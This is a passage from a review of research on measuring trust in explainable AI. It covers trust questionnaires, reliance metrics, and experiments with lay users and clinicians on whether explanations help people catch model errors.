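In McGrath and colleagues' studies, trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. This evidence is weaker than it seems because respondents had only read about the system and answered both sets of questions in one sitting.

Questionnaires can therefore detect a loss of trust after an obvious failure, but an unfaithful explanation is rarely so obvious. To validate their satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire is valid, based on this result and a survey of 35 practitioners, most of whom rated its statements essential or useful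 for measuring satisfaction. The survey supports the choice of statements, but only the eight-person study tested whether the scores separate good explanations from bad ones. The bad explanations in that study were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so it does not show how people would rate a clear, detailed explanation that misdescribes the model. Respondents also rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the tool, but their ratings show only whether they think it does.

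### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues found correlations of about -0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that they were opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of -0.70. They then used factor analysis to test how many underlying attitudes were needed to explain the answers. A model with a single attitude scored 0.887 on one index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good, while a model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust scored 0.952. The two-attitude model also did better on another index, where a good score is below 0.06, but its score of 0.103 was still too high to be good.

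Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (-0.17), which is further evidence that the two are not exact opposites. If they were, the correlations would be the same size.

At first sight, the correlation of -0.6 in Newen and colleagues' study is even stronger evidence that trust and distrust are separate. But inconsistent answers weaken any correlation, and statisticians have a standard correction for this:

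$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{trust}}\;\alpha_{\text{distrust}}}}=\frac{-0.6}{\sqrt{0.729\times 0.684}}\approx -0.85$$

The same correction changes Scharowski and colleagues' correlation only from -0.70 to about -0.77, because their alphas were higher (0.94 and 0.88). Their study is therefore the better evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The correlation also combines ratings of working and failing systems, which makes trust and distrust look more like opposites than they would among people judging the same system.

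The second factor may instead come from the wording of Jian's questionnaire. All its distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, left open whether distrust is a separate attitude or a product of such errors. The later study acknowledges the same possibility but argues that theory gives good reasons to separate trust from distrust. A questionnaire that measured both trust and distrust with a mix of positive and negative statements would help settle this.

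Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide differences between users. For example, a radiologist who has just met a model might give every statement a 2 because she has no grounds yet to trust or distrust it. A colleague might give every statement a 6 because he trusts the model on pneumonia but has seen it miss fractures. Jian's single score puts them at 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale. Separate scores would show that she needs experience with the model and that he already knows where to be careful.

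Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against combining the statements. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements in the same questionnaire but averaged all 12. Their short form has no distrust statements, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish a newcomer's caution from active suspicion.

### What goes wrong when researchers adapt questionnaires

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaire they use, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works.

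Newen and colleagues made a larger change by asking about the explanation instead of the system. Respondents had to rate statements such as "The explanation works without mistakes" and "The actions of the explanation can have negative consequences". An explanation does not act, so respondents had to guess what the second statement meant. Some may have rated the model instead, which would be a serious confusion because trusting an explanation can be a reason to distrust the model. A technical error also removed one of the trust statements.

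The results were hard to interpret. The two groups' trust scores did not differ, but distrust was slightly higher among people who saw the visual map (p = 0.070). Newen and colleagues called this difference significant, although they had set their threshold at 0.05.

*Assessing and Quantifying Perceived Trust in Interpretable Clinical Decision Support* (Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues, 2026) calculates trust from a satisfaction questionnaire. Fifteen healthcare professionals diagnosed suspected COVID-19 cases from blood tests, first alone and then with a model that explained its advice. They rated the explanations on an altered version of Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire and estimated how much each aspect of satisfaction, such as completeness, affected their trust. Software combined these answers into a trust score for each person. The explanations increased trust for some and reduced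 it for others.

The scores correlated moderately to strongly with how far people's diagnoses shifted towards the model's advice, which is some evidence that the scores measured something real. But the method assumes that trust comes from satisfaction with explanations. A doctor who trusted the model because of its record at her hospital could not have expressed this.

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports a talk that Simone Stumpf gave at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In the talk, "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", she recalled that in 2016 the field wanted explanations to help people without AI expertise understand a system and trust it appropriately. Yet many studies never test explanations on people, and those that do lack consistent measures. In another talk, Timo Speith described a review of 160 publications that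 had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. He urged researchers to specify whether they are measuring people's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Newen and colleagues' reworded statements show why being specific also matters when measuring trust.

The seminar's participants also recommended comparing what people think they understand with what they actually understand. A respondent might rate the statement "I can predict how the model will behave" and then try to predict its outputs. If she agrees strongly but predicts badly, the explanation has made her overconfident, and evaluators who measured only her satisfaction would count it as a success.

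Most studies also measure trust only once, at the end. Hoffman and colleagues recommended measuring it repeatedly because trust changes with experience. A doctor might trust a model after a clear explanation, lose that trust when it makes a mistake no human would make, and slowly regain some of it. A single survey could measure her trust at any of these points. The best argument for the three-statement form is that she could fill it in after every few cases.

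### What clinicians say they want

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights. All of them rated transparency as important or very important.

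The two percentages are compatible because one concerns what would increase trust and the other concerns AI as it is now. In the second, the other 53% did not all consider AI unreliable, since the median answer was neutral and no more than about a quarter disagreed. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in their clinical work, so most were judging tools they had not used. They were also volunteers and may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

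The 79% figure reflects what clinicians believe about the effect of explanations, and they could be wrong. Experiments that gave clinicians explanations have had mixed results. Darla and colleagues included the statement that understanding a model would increase trust in their three-statement trust scale, which had an acceptable alpha of 0.743. A clinician who distrusted every existing model could strongly agree with that statement, which would raise her trust score.

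Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three-quarters of the clinicians would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for one in intensive care. However, when five doctors and advanced practitioners discussed a case of septic shock in interviews, they were more sceptical about using AI for routine decisions, such as choosing the first fluids, than for complex ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but their answers suggest that the severity of the illness and the difficulty of the decision affect trust differently, which a survey that asks only about the patient would miss.

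Interviews are better than questionnaires at showing why people trust a model. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a model that suggests which treatment programme suits a patient. The psychologists first made sense of the output, then considered the risks, and finally decided under what conditions they would rely on it. They accepted it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, provided it had safeguards like warnings of suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance.

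The psychologists liked seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They were responding to the explanations' plausibility, but unfaithful explanations can also be plausible. The performance data they requested is a better safeguard, because it could show them that the model was failing.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Participants looked at three example patients in a mock-up that used LIME to show which factors had influenced a risk prediction. They said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgments of risk, and they described trust as conditional and developing over time. But the model was not running, and the researchers had filled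 in the risk levels as illustrations, so participants' trust could not have depended on whether the predictions were right.

### From stated trust to deserved trust

These answers are good evidence of what clinicians feel they need and whether they are willing to adopt a tool. A hospital should want to know this before buying one, because even an accurate model doesn't help if clinicians don't use it. Preferences are a less certain guide to design. In Darla and colleagues' interviews, 10 of 11 clinicians preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a prescription change over one that made the change automatically, but the researchers warn that busy staff may miss optional alerts. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Following this preference might make clinicians more likely to accept the tool, but it would hide something they need to know to judge its advice.

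People's answers alone cannot show whether their trust is deserved, because that depends on the model and the explanation. A questionnaire can still help if researchers vary what people are asked to trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' test compares trust before and after a change in the model's quality, and the same approach would work for explanations. Researchers could show some clinicians a faithful explanation of a prediction and others an equally fluent but false one. If both groups gave similar trust ratings, the questionnaire would be measuring how convincing the explanations were, and a high score would not be a reason to use them.

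## Experiments with consumers and other lay users

Researchers test whether people rely on a model the way they say they would by giving them a task, showing them the model's advice with or without an explanation, and recording their decisions. Most participants are ordinary adults recruited and paid online, so the results apply more to explanations in credit letters than to explanations of X-ray readings.

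### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's advice. Agreement can be high even if the advice had no influence, because people might have reached the same answers alone. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer both before and after showing the advice. The switching rate is how often people who first disagreed with the model change to its answer. For numerical estimates, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used the weight of advice:

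$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's, and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. A loan officer who puts an applicant's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and moves to 35% has given the advice a weight of 0.75. Because the formula ignores direction, she would get the same score for moving away from the advice, to 5%.

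These measures do not account for whether the advice is correct. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. Error detection is the share of the model's mistakes that people identify. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, measures understanding rather than reliance.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

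| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Correct final decisions | 82% | 83% |

The explanation raises agreement from 90% to 95%, which a study of trust might report as a success, but it also raises over-reliance from 70% to 80%. The officer makes one more correct decision overall, because she rejects three fewer pieces of good advice and accepts two more pieces of bad advice. However, if accepting bad advice is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the explanation does more harm than good.

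Measures of over-reliance also need a baseline. In a yes-or-no task, someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would still appear to accept about half of its wrong advice.

Judging each decision by its outcome can also be unfair to the person who made it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know. A novice who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time has an over-reliance of 100%, but she may have no better strategy.

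### How faithful an explanation must be to teach people anything

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used forward simulation to test whether people learn less from less faithful explanations. The researchers showed 200 university graduates charts of a wandering line and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each chart A or B. Each line contained a peak if the label was A or a valley if it was B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the label, but participants had to work out what to look for there. They practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

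Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch of the chart. At the lower levels, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. The shifts were small, about 9 of the chart's 200 time points at the 70% level, and the style of the heatmaps stayed the same.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the pattern |
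|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive; the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But predictions at 70% were already close to chance, so they could not get much worse.

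Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, and nine named a wrong one. They may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the model, or they may have struggled to put an abstract shape into words. A person who succeeds at forward simulation may therefore still be unable to explain the decision to someone else.

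People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, which did barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Their ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

This is the most direct evidence so far that faithfulness matters to users, but a lender cannot use it to set a pass mark. The 85% refers to overlap with a region the researchers planted. It does not correspond to any particular score on a deletion test, which a lender is more likely to have.

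In a smaller study, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated written explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications. Their trust ratings were 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with the study's measure of faithfulness, but that measure was agreement with the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

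### Why understanding a model may not help people catch its mistakes

An applicant or loan officer might be able to predict a model's output and still not notice when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found early evidence of this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw how the model calculated each prediction, by adding up amounts such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

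People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although on ordinary apartments most people would have done better if they had followed the model's advice.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate for it was far too high as a result. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not, even though the workings showed exactly where the error came from. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

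The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who could see the model's workings also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. Both changes drew attention to the apartment, which people had apparently neglected while studying the model's calculation.

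### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a much larger test on credit in February 2025. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five profiles with the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to it. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they did not know, and they earned money for correct answers.

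The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list showed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from, and the average for past applicants. It did not show which items the algorithm had used.
- The factor list showed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
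- The combined explanation added sources and averages to the factor list.
- The combined explanation with a rule also stated the exact condition that led to the decision.

Two of the five decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it considered several facts about the applicant's borrowing but not an income of £280,000.

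The table shows the results for the data list, which was the baseline, and each other explanation's difference from it in percentage points.

| Outcome | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly, on average | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
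| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The explanations that revealed more about the algorithm made people more satisfied and more confident but worse at judging its decisions. The differences for the two correct decisions were not statistically significant, so people who saw the data list were better at telling bad refusals from good ones, not just more likely to challenge any decision.

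The confidence question in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could truthfully claim to be confident about objecting and still fail to notice an error, so the answers do not show that people overrated their ability to find mistakes. They do show that a survey of confidence would have favoured the less effective explanations.

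The best explanation depended on the error because the errors called for different kinds of checking. To find the wrong data, participants only had to compare the explanation with the profile. The factor list was shorter than the data list, which may have made the mismatch easier to see. The other two errors were in the algorithm's logic, so the explanation matched the profile and participants had to judge whether a person with that income deserved a refusal. Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the logic led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense.

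The effect of the rule supports this suggestion. One rule was, in essence, to reject an applicant who had a late payment, had paid off very little credit and was using most of their limit. A participant could confirm that the applicant met every condition and then accept the refusal without thinking about income. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered the share who challenged the refusal based on one factor from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored income from 36% to 31%. Since the two explanations were otherwise identical, the rule must have caused these drops. However, the experiment did not test how participants reasoned, and Belton and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis.

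These results do not show that applicants need less information. The data list often had the most rows. It also showed the applicant's high income next to the average, while the other explanations left income out whenever the algorithm had not used it. All participants could see the income in the profile, but those with the data list saw it twice. A factor list that also named the important facts the algorithm had ignored might have done better than any of the four explanations.

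The letters said the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so applicants had to do more than notice a bad decision. Among people who challenged the refusal that ignored income, 61% of those with the data list chose the right reason from a menu, compared with 41% to 45% of the other groups. Multiplying these shares by the shares who challenged the refusal shows that about 31% of everyone with the data list both challenged it and chose the right reason, compared with 14% to 17% of the others. For the wrong data, the factor list also did better at helping people name the reason, with 80% choosing correctly compared with 69%.

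Better knowledge of the algorithm did not prevent these mistakes. People with the factor list were 18 points more likely to identify the change that would most improve an applicant's chances. They had learned from the letter, as intended, which factors affected the algorithm's decisions, but they were less likely to object when it relied on the wrong ones.

The average result also depends on the choice of cases. Two of the three errors were in the algorithm's logic, and all three were refusals. If most of a lender's errors came from bad data, the factor list might do slightly better overall. The researchers also used their own simplified model of who would miss payments to define a correct decision, and a real lender might have good reasons to refuse some of the applicants the researchers considered safe. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether any of the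 four types was better than no explanation.

### Gaps between stated and shown trust

People's reported trust can also differ from their willingness to let a model decide. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with a model and its SHAP explanations. For each of 20 more, they could answer themselves or delegate to the model without seeing its prediction. They gained 15 points for a correct answer and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

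Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although almost nine in ten had little or no knowledge of mushrooms. They were wrong in 44.8% of the cases they decided themselves, while the model was wrong in 19.67% of the cases they delegated to it. At those rates, someone facing the larger penalty would lose about 3 points per mushroom by deciding alone and gain about 7 by delegating. Yet by the end, most participants said they tended to trust the model.

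Neither the size of the penalty nor whether the explanation let people change the inputs significantly affected delegation. But participants saw explanations only during practice, so the study does not show whether an explanation beside each mushroom would have changed their choices.

Delegating without seeing the model's answer is a strict test of trust, because a person who would accept the model's advice after seeing it might still refuse to delegate if she enjoys the task or feels responsible for the result. The questionnaire answers could therefore be true despite the gap, but a lender could not use them to predict how many customers would let a model decide for them.

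*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people what a model does badly can correct misplaced trust. In the study, 418 UK adults looked at 15 skin-cancer predictions, each with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group received basic information and no examples. Another group saw a confident and an unconfident prediction, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output.

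The warning did not make people more cautious. Those who received it rated their trust in individual predictions at about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group with basic information. Answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ between groups after the researchers accounted for how readily people already trusted AI. People's ratings also did not move closer to the model's real performance over the 15 cases, but they were never told when the model was wrong.

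Ventura and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the disclosure of limitations. Results from a third group of participants cast doubt on this explanation. That group saw both kinds of example without the warning about altered photographs, and its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the warned group. The examples or the additional information may have raised trust, with the warning adding little. Participants also only rated the predictions, so the study does not show whether the warning would have changed what they did about a suspicious mole.

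### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer cheap to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,b>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal this, $b$ is the benefit of correcting the mistake, and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation helps if it raises $d$ or lowers $c$. If reading it takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people may reasonably accept the advice without looking.

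They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier. In other experiments, over-reliance fell more with explanations that were easier to follow than a written list of turns, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

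This success had little to do with faithfulness, because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right whether or not the AI used that path to find it. Fok argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. In a credit decision, for example, an applicant can check whether the lender's records are accurate, but no explanation can let her verify that she would have defaulted.

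Researchers can also make people think harder without improving the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried several ways of doing this, including making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People over-relied on the AI less, but they also rejected more correct advice. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### What small stakes leave unknown

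Participants in these experiments lost at most a few pounds for a mistake, and often nothing. Higher stakes might make people more careful. Larger rewards did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments, but larger penalties made no significant difference in the mushroom study. Both involved sums far smaller than a loan, so neither shows how a family would respond to being refused a mortgage.

Real applicants also have reasons to accept or challenge a decision that are unrelated to whether it is right. In the FCA's experiment, 94% of people with the data list accepted the correct refusal, and they earned money for doing so. A real applicant who needs the loan might challenge it anyway. Others might not contest a wrongful refusal because they never read the letter, or because they recognise the error but lack the time.

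The experiments also gave participants unusual reason to look for errors. The FCA's participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and it did so in three of the five cases. People who seldom see a model fail may stop checking, and a half-hour session cannot show how habits change over months. A lender could study this in practice by randomly assigning explanations to real applicants and recording which refusals they challenged and which of those it then overturned. It would also have to review a sample of unchallenged refusals, since those include the errors that the explanations failed to reveal.

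## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians can often judge a case without the model, unlike most people in the mushroom and maze experiments. A doctor who sees a pneumonia model's heatmap highlight a patient's spine should know something is wrong. Experiments with clinicians test whether this expertise lets them use explanations to catch a model's mistakes.

### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without the model and six with its predictions. For three of those six, the researchers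 had deliberately biased the model. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The team trained it to estimate age but presented it as a pneumonia model, so it rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

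| | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, accuracy without heatmaps fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

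The heatmaps failed even though they were faithful: they pointed to bones, and the model really was using signs of age. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the flaw obvious and expected participants to notice it. Clinicians who don't notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong place are even less likely to catch a model that uses the right part of the lung but misreads it. Training might help, since nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

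### Dermatologists' trust and accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. Clinicians worked alone in the first phase and saw an AI model's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features the model had detected, described in dermatologists' terms and outlined on the image.

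Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis, then to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without, though this difference could have been due to chance.

Their overall average trust score rose from about 6.72 to 6.95, or 3.5%. The reported increase of 17.52% appears to be an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

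The extra trust was also poorly directed. In the third phase, clinicians could see how certain the model was, yet their trust averaged 6.95 for high-certainty predictions and 6.96 for low-certainty ones. Trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed across the second and third phases. A model will give clinicians little help when they are wrong if they trust it mainly when it agrees with them.

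*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), a later study by the same group, found a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when explanations were added, a statistically significant difference equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. In both studies, however, clinicians saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed with the model's help, so a second look might have improved their accuracy without any explanation.

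The later study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With explanations, they fixated on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. The gap was almost as large without explanations (19.6 against 14.2), so disagreement seems to have made them look more closely.

### Deference to written reasons

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might explain a model better than images do, and language models can now write that text. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

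In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three each received written advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

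Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 points over those working alone and by 7.2 points over those given only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Better advice may account for part of the advantage. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at patients for whom GPT-4's advice was equally right or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group still scored higher than the diagnosis-only group, 94.0% against 89.6%, but the difference was no longer significant. They note that this comparison drops the cases in which the format mattered most. The step-by-step group also did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

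Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their view that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, almost the same as the 30.6% in the diagnosis-only group. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% if the reasoning was right. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, errors in the reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group, so a radiologist could have raised her score by copying its diagnoses.

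The step-by-step reasoning did not increase deference to wrong advice, but the ranked list apparently did. Radiologists shown the list followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. These results come from very few patients, since GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 when it gave step-by-step reasoning and seven when it gave the list.

Citations can also make an answer persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what the physicians did when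 their first answer or CORA's answer was wrong.

| | Physician thought at least one source supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Looking for support in the sources was a sensible strategy, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

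The experiment does not establish that the citations caused physicians to change their minds. Physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and someone who already found CORA's answer persuasive might have read its sources generously. Nobody saw the answers without citations, so it is also unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

### What the pooled evidence shows

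*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and counted how many reported a positive effect from explanations.

| Outcome | Assessments | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic performance | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

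These counts make explanations look more useful than they are, because the review included studies that compared explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compared it with unexplained AI. In one of the studies it lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with the model and heatmaps. Most of the improvement came from the model's predictions, and the 0.8 points from the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

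Most of the studies were also small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51. The review rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The largest, with 118 participants, was the only one with both random assignment to separate groups and a sample size calculated in advance, but its participants were not medical experts. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment cannot be among the 51, since it had 457 participants, more than half as many as all the reviewed studies combined (861).

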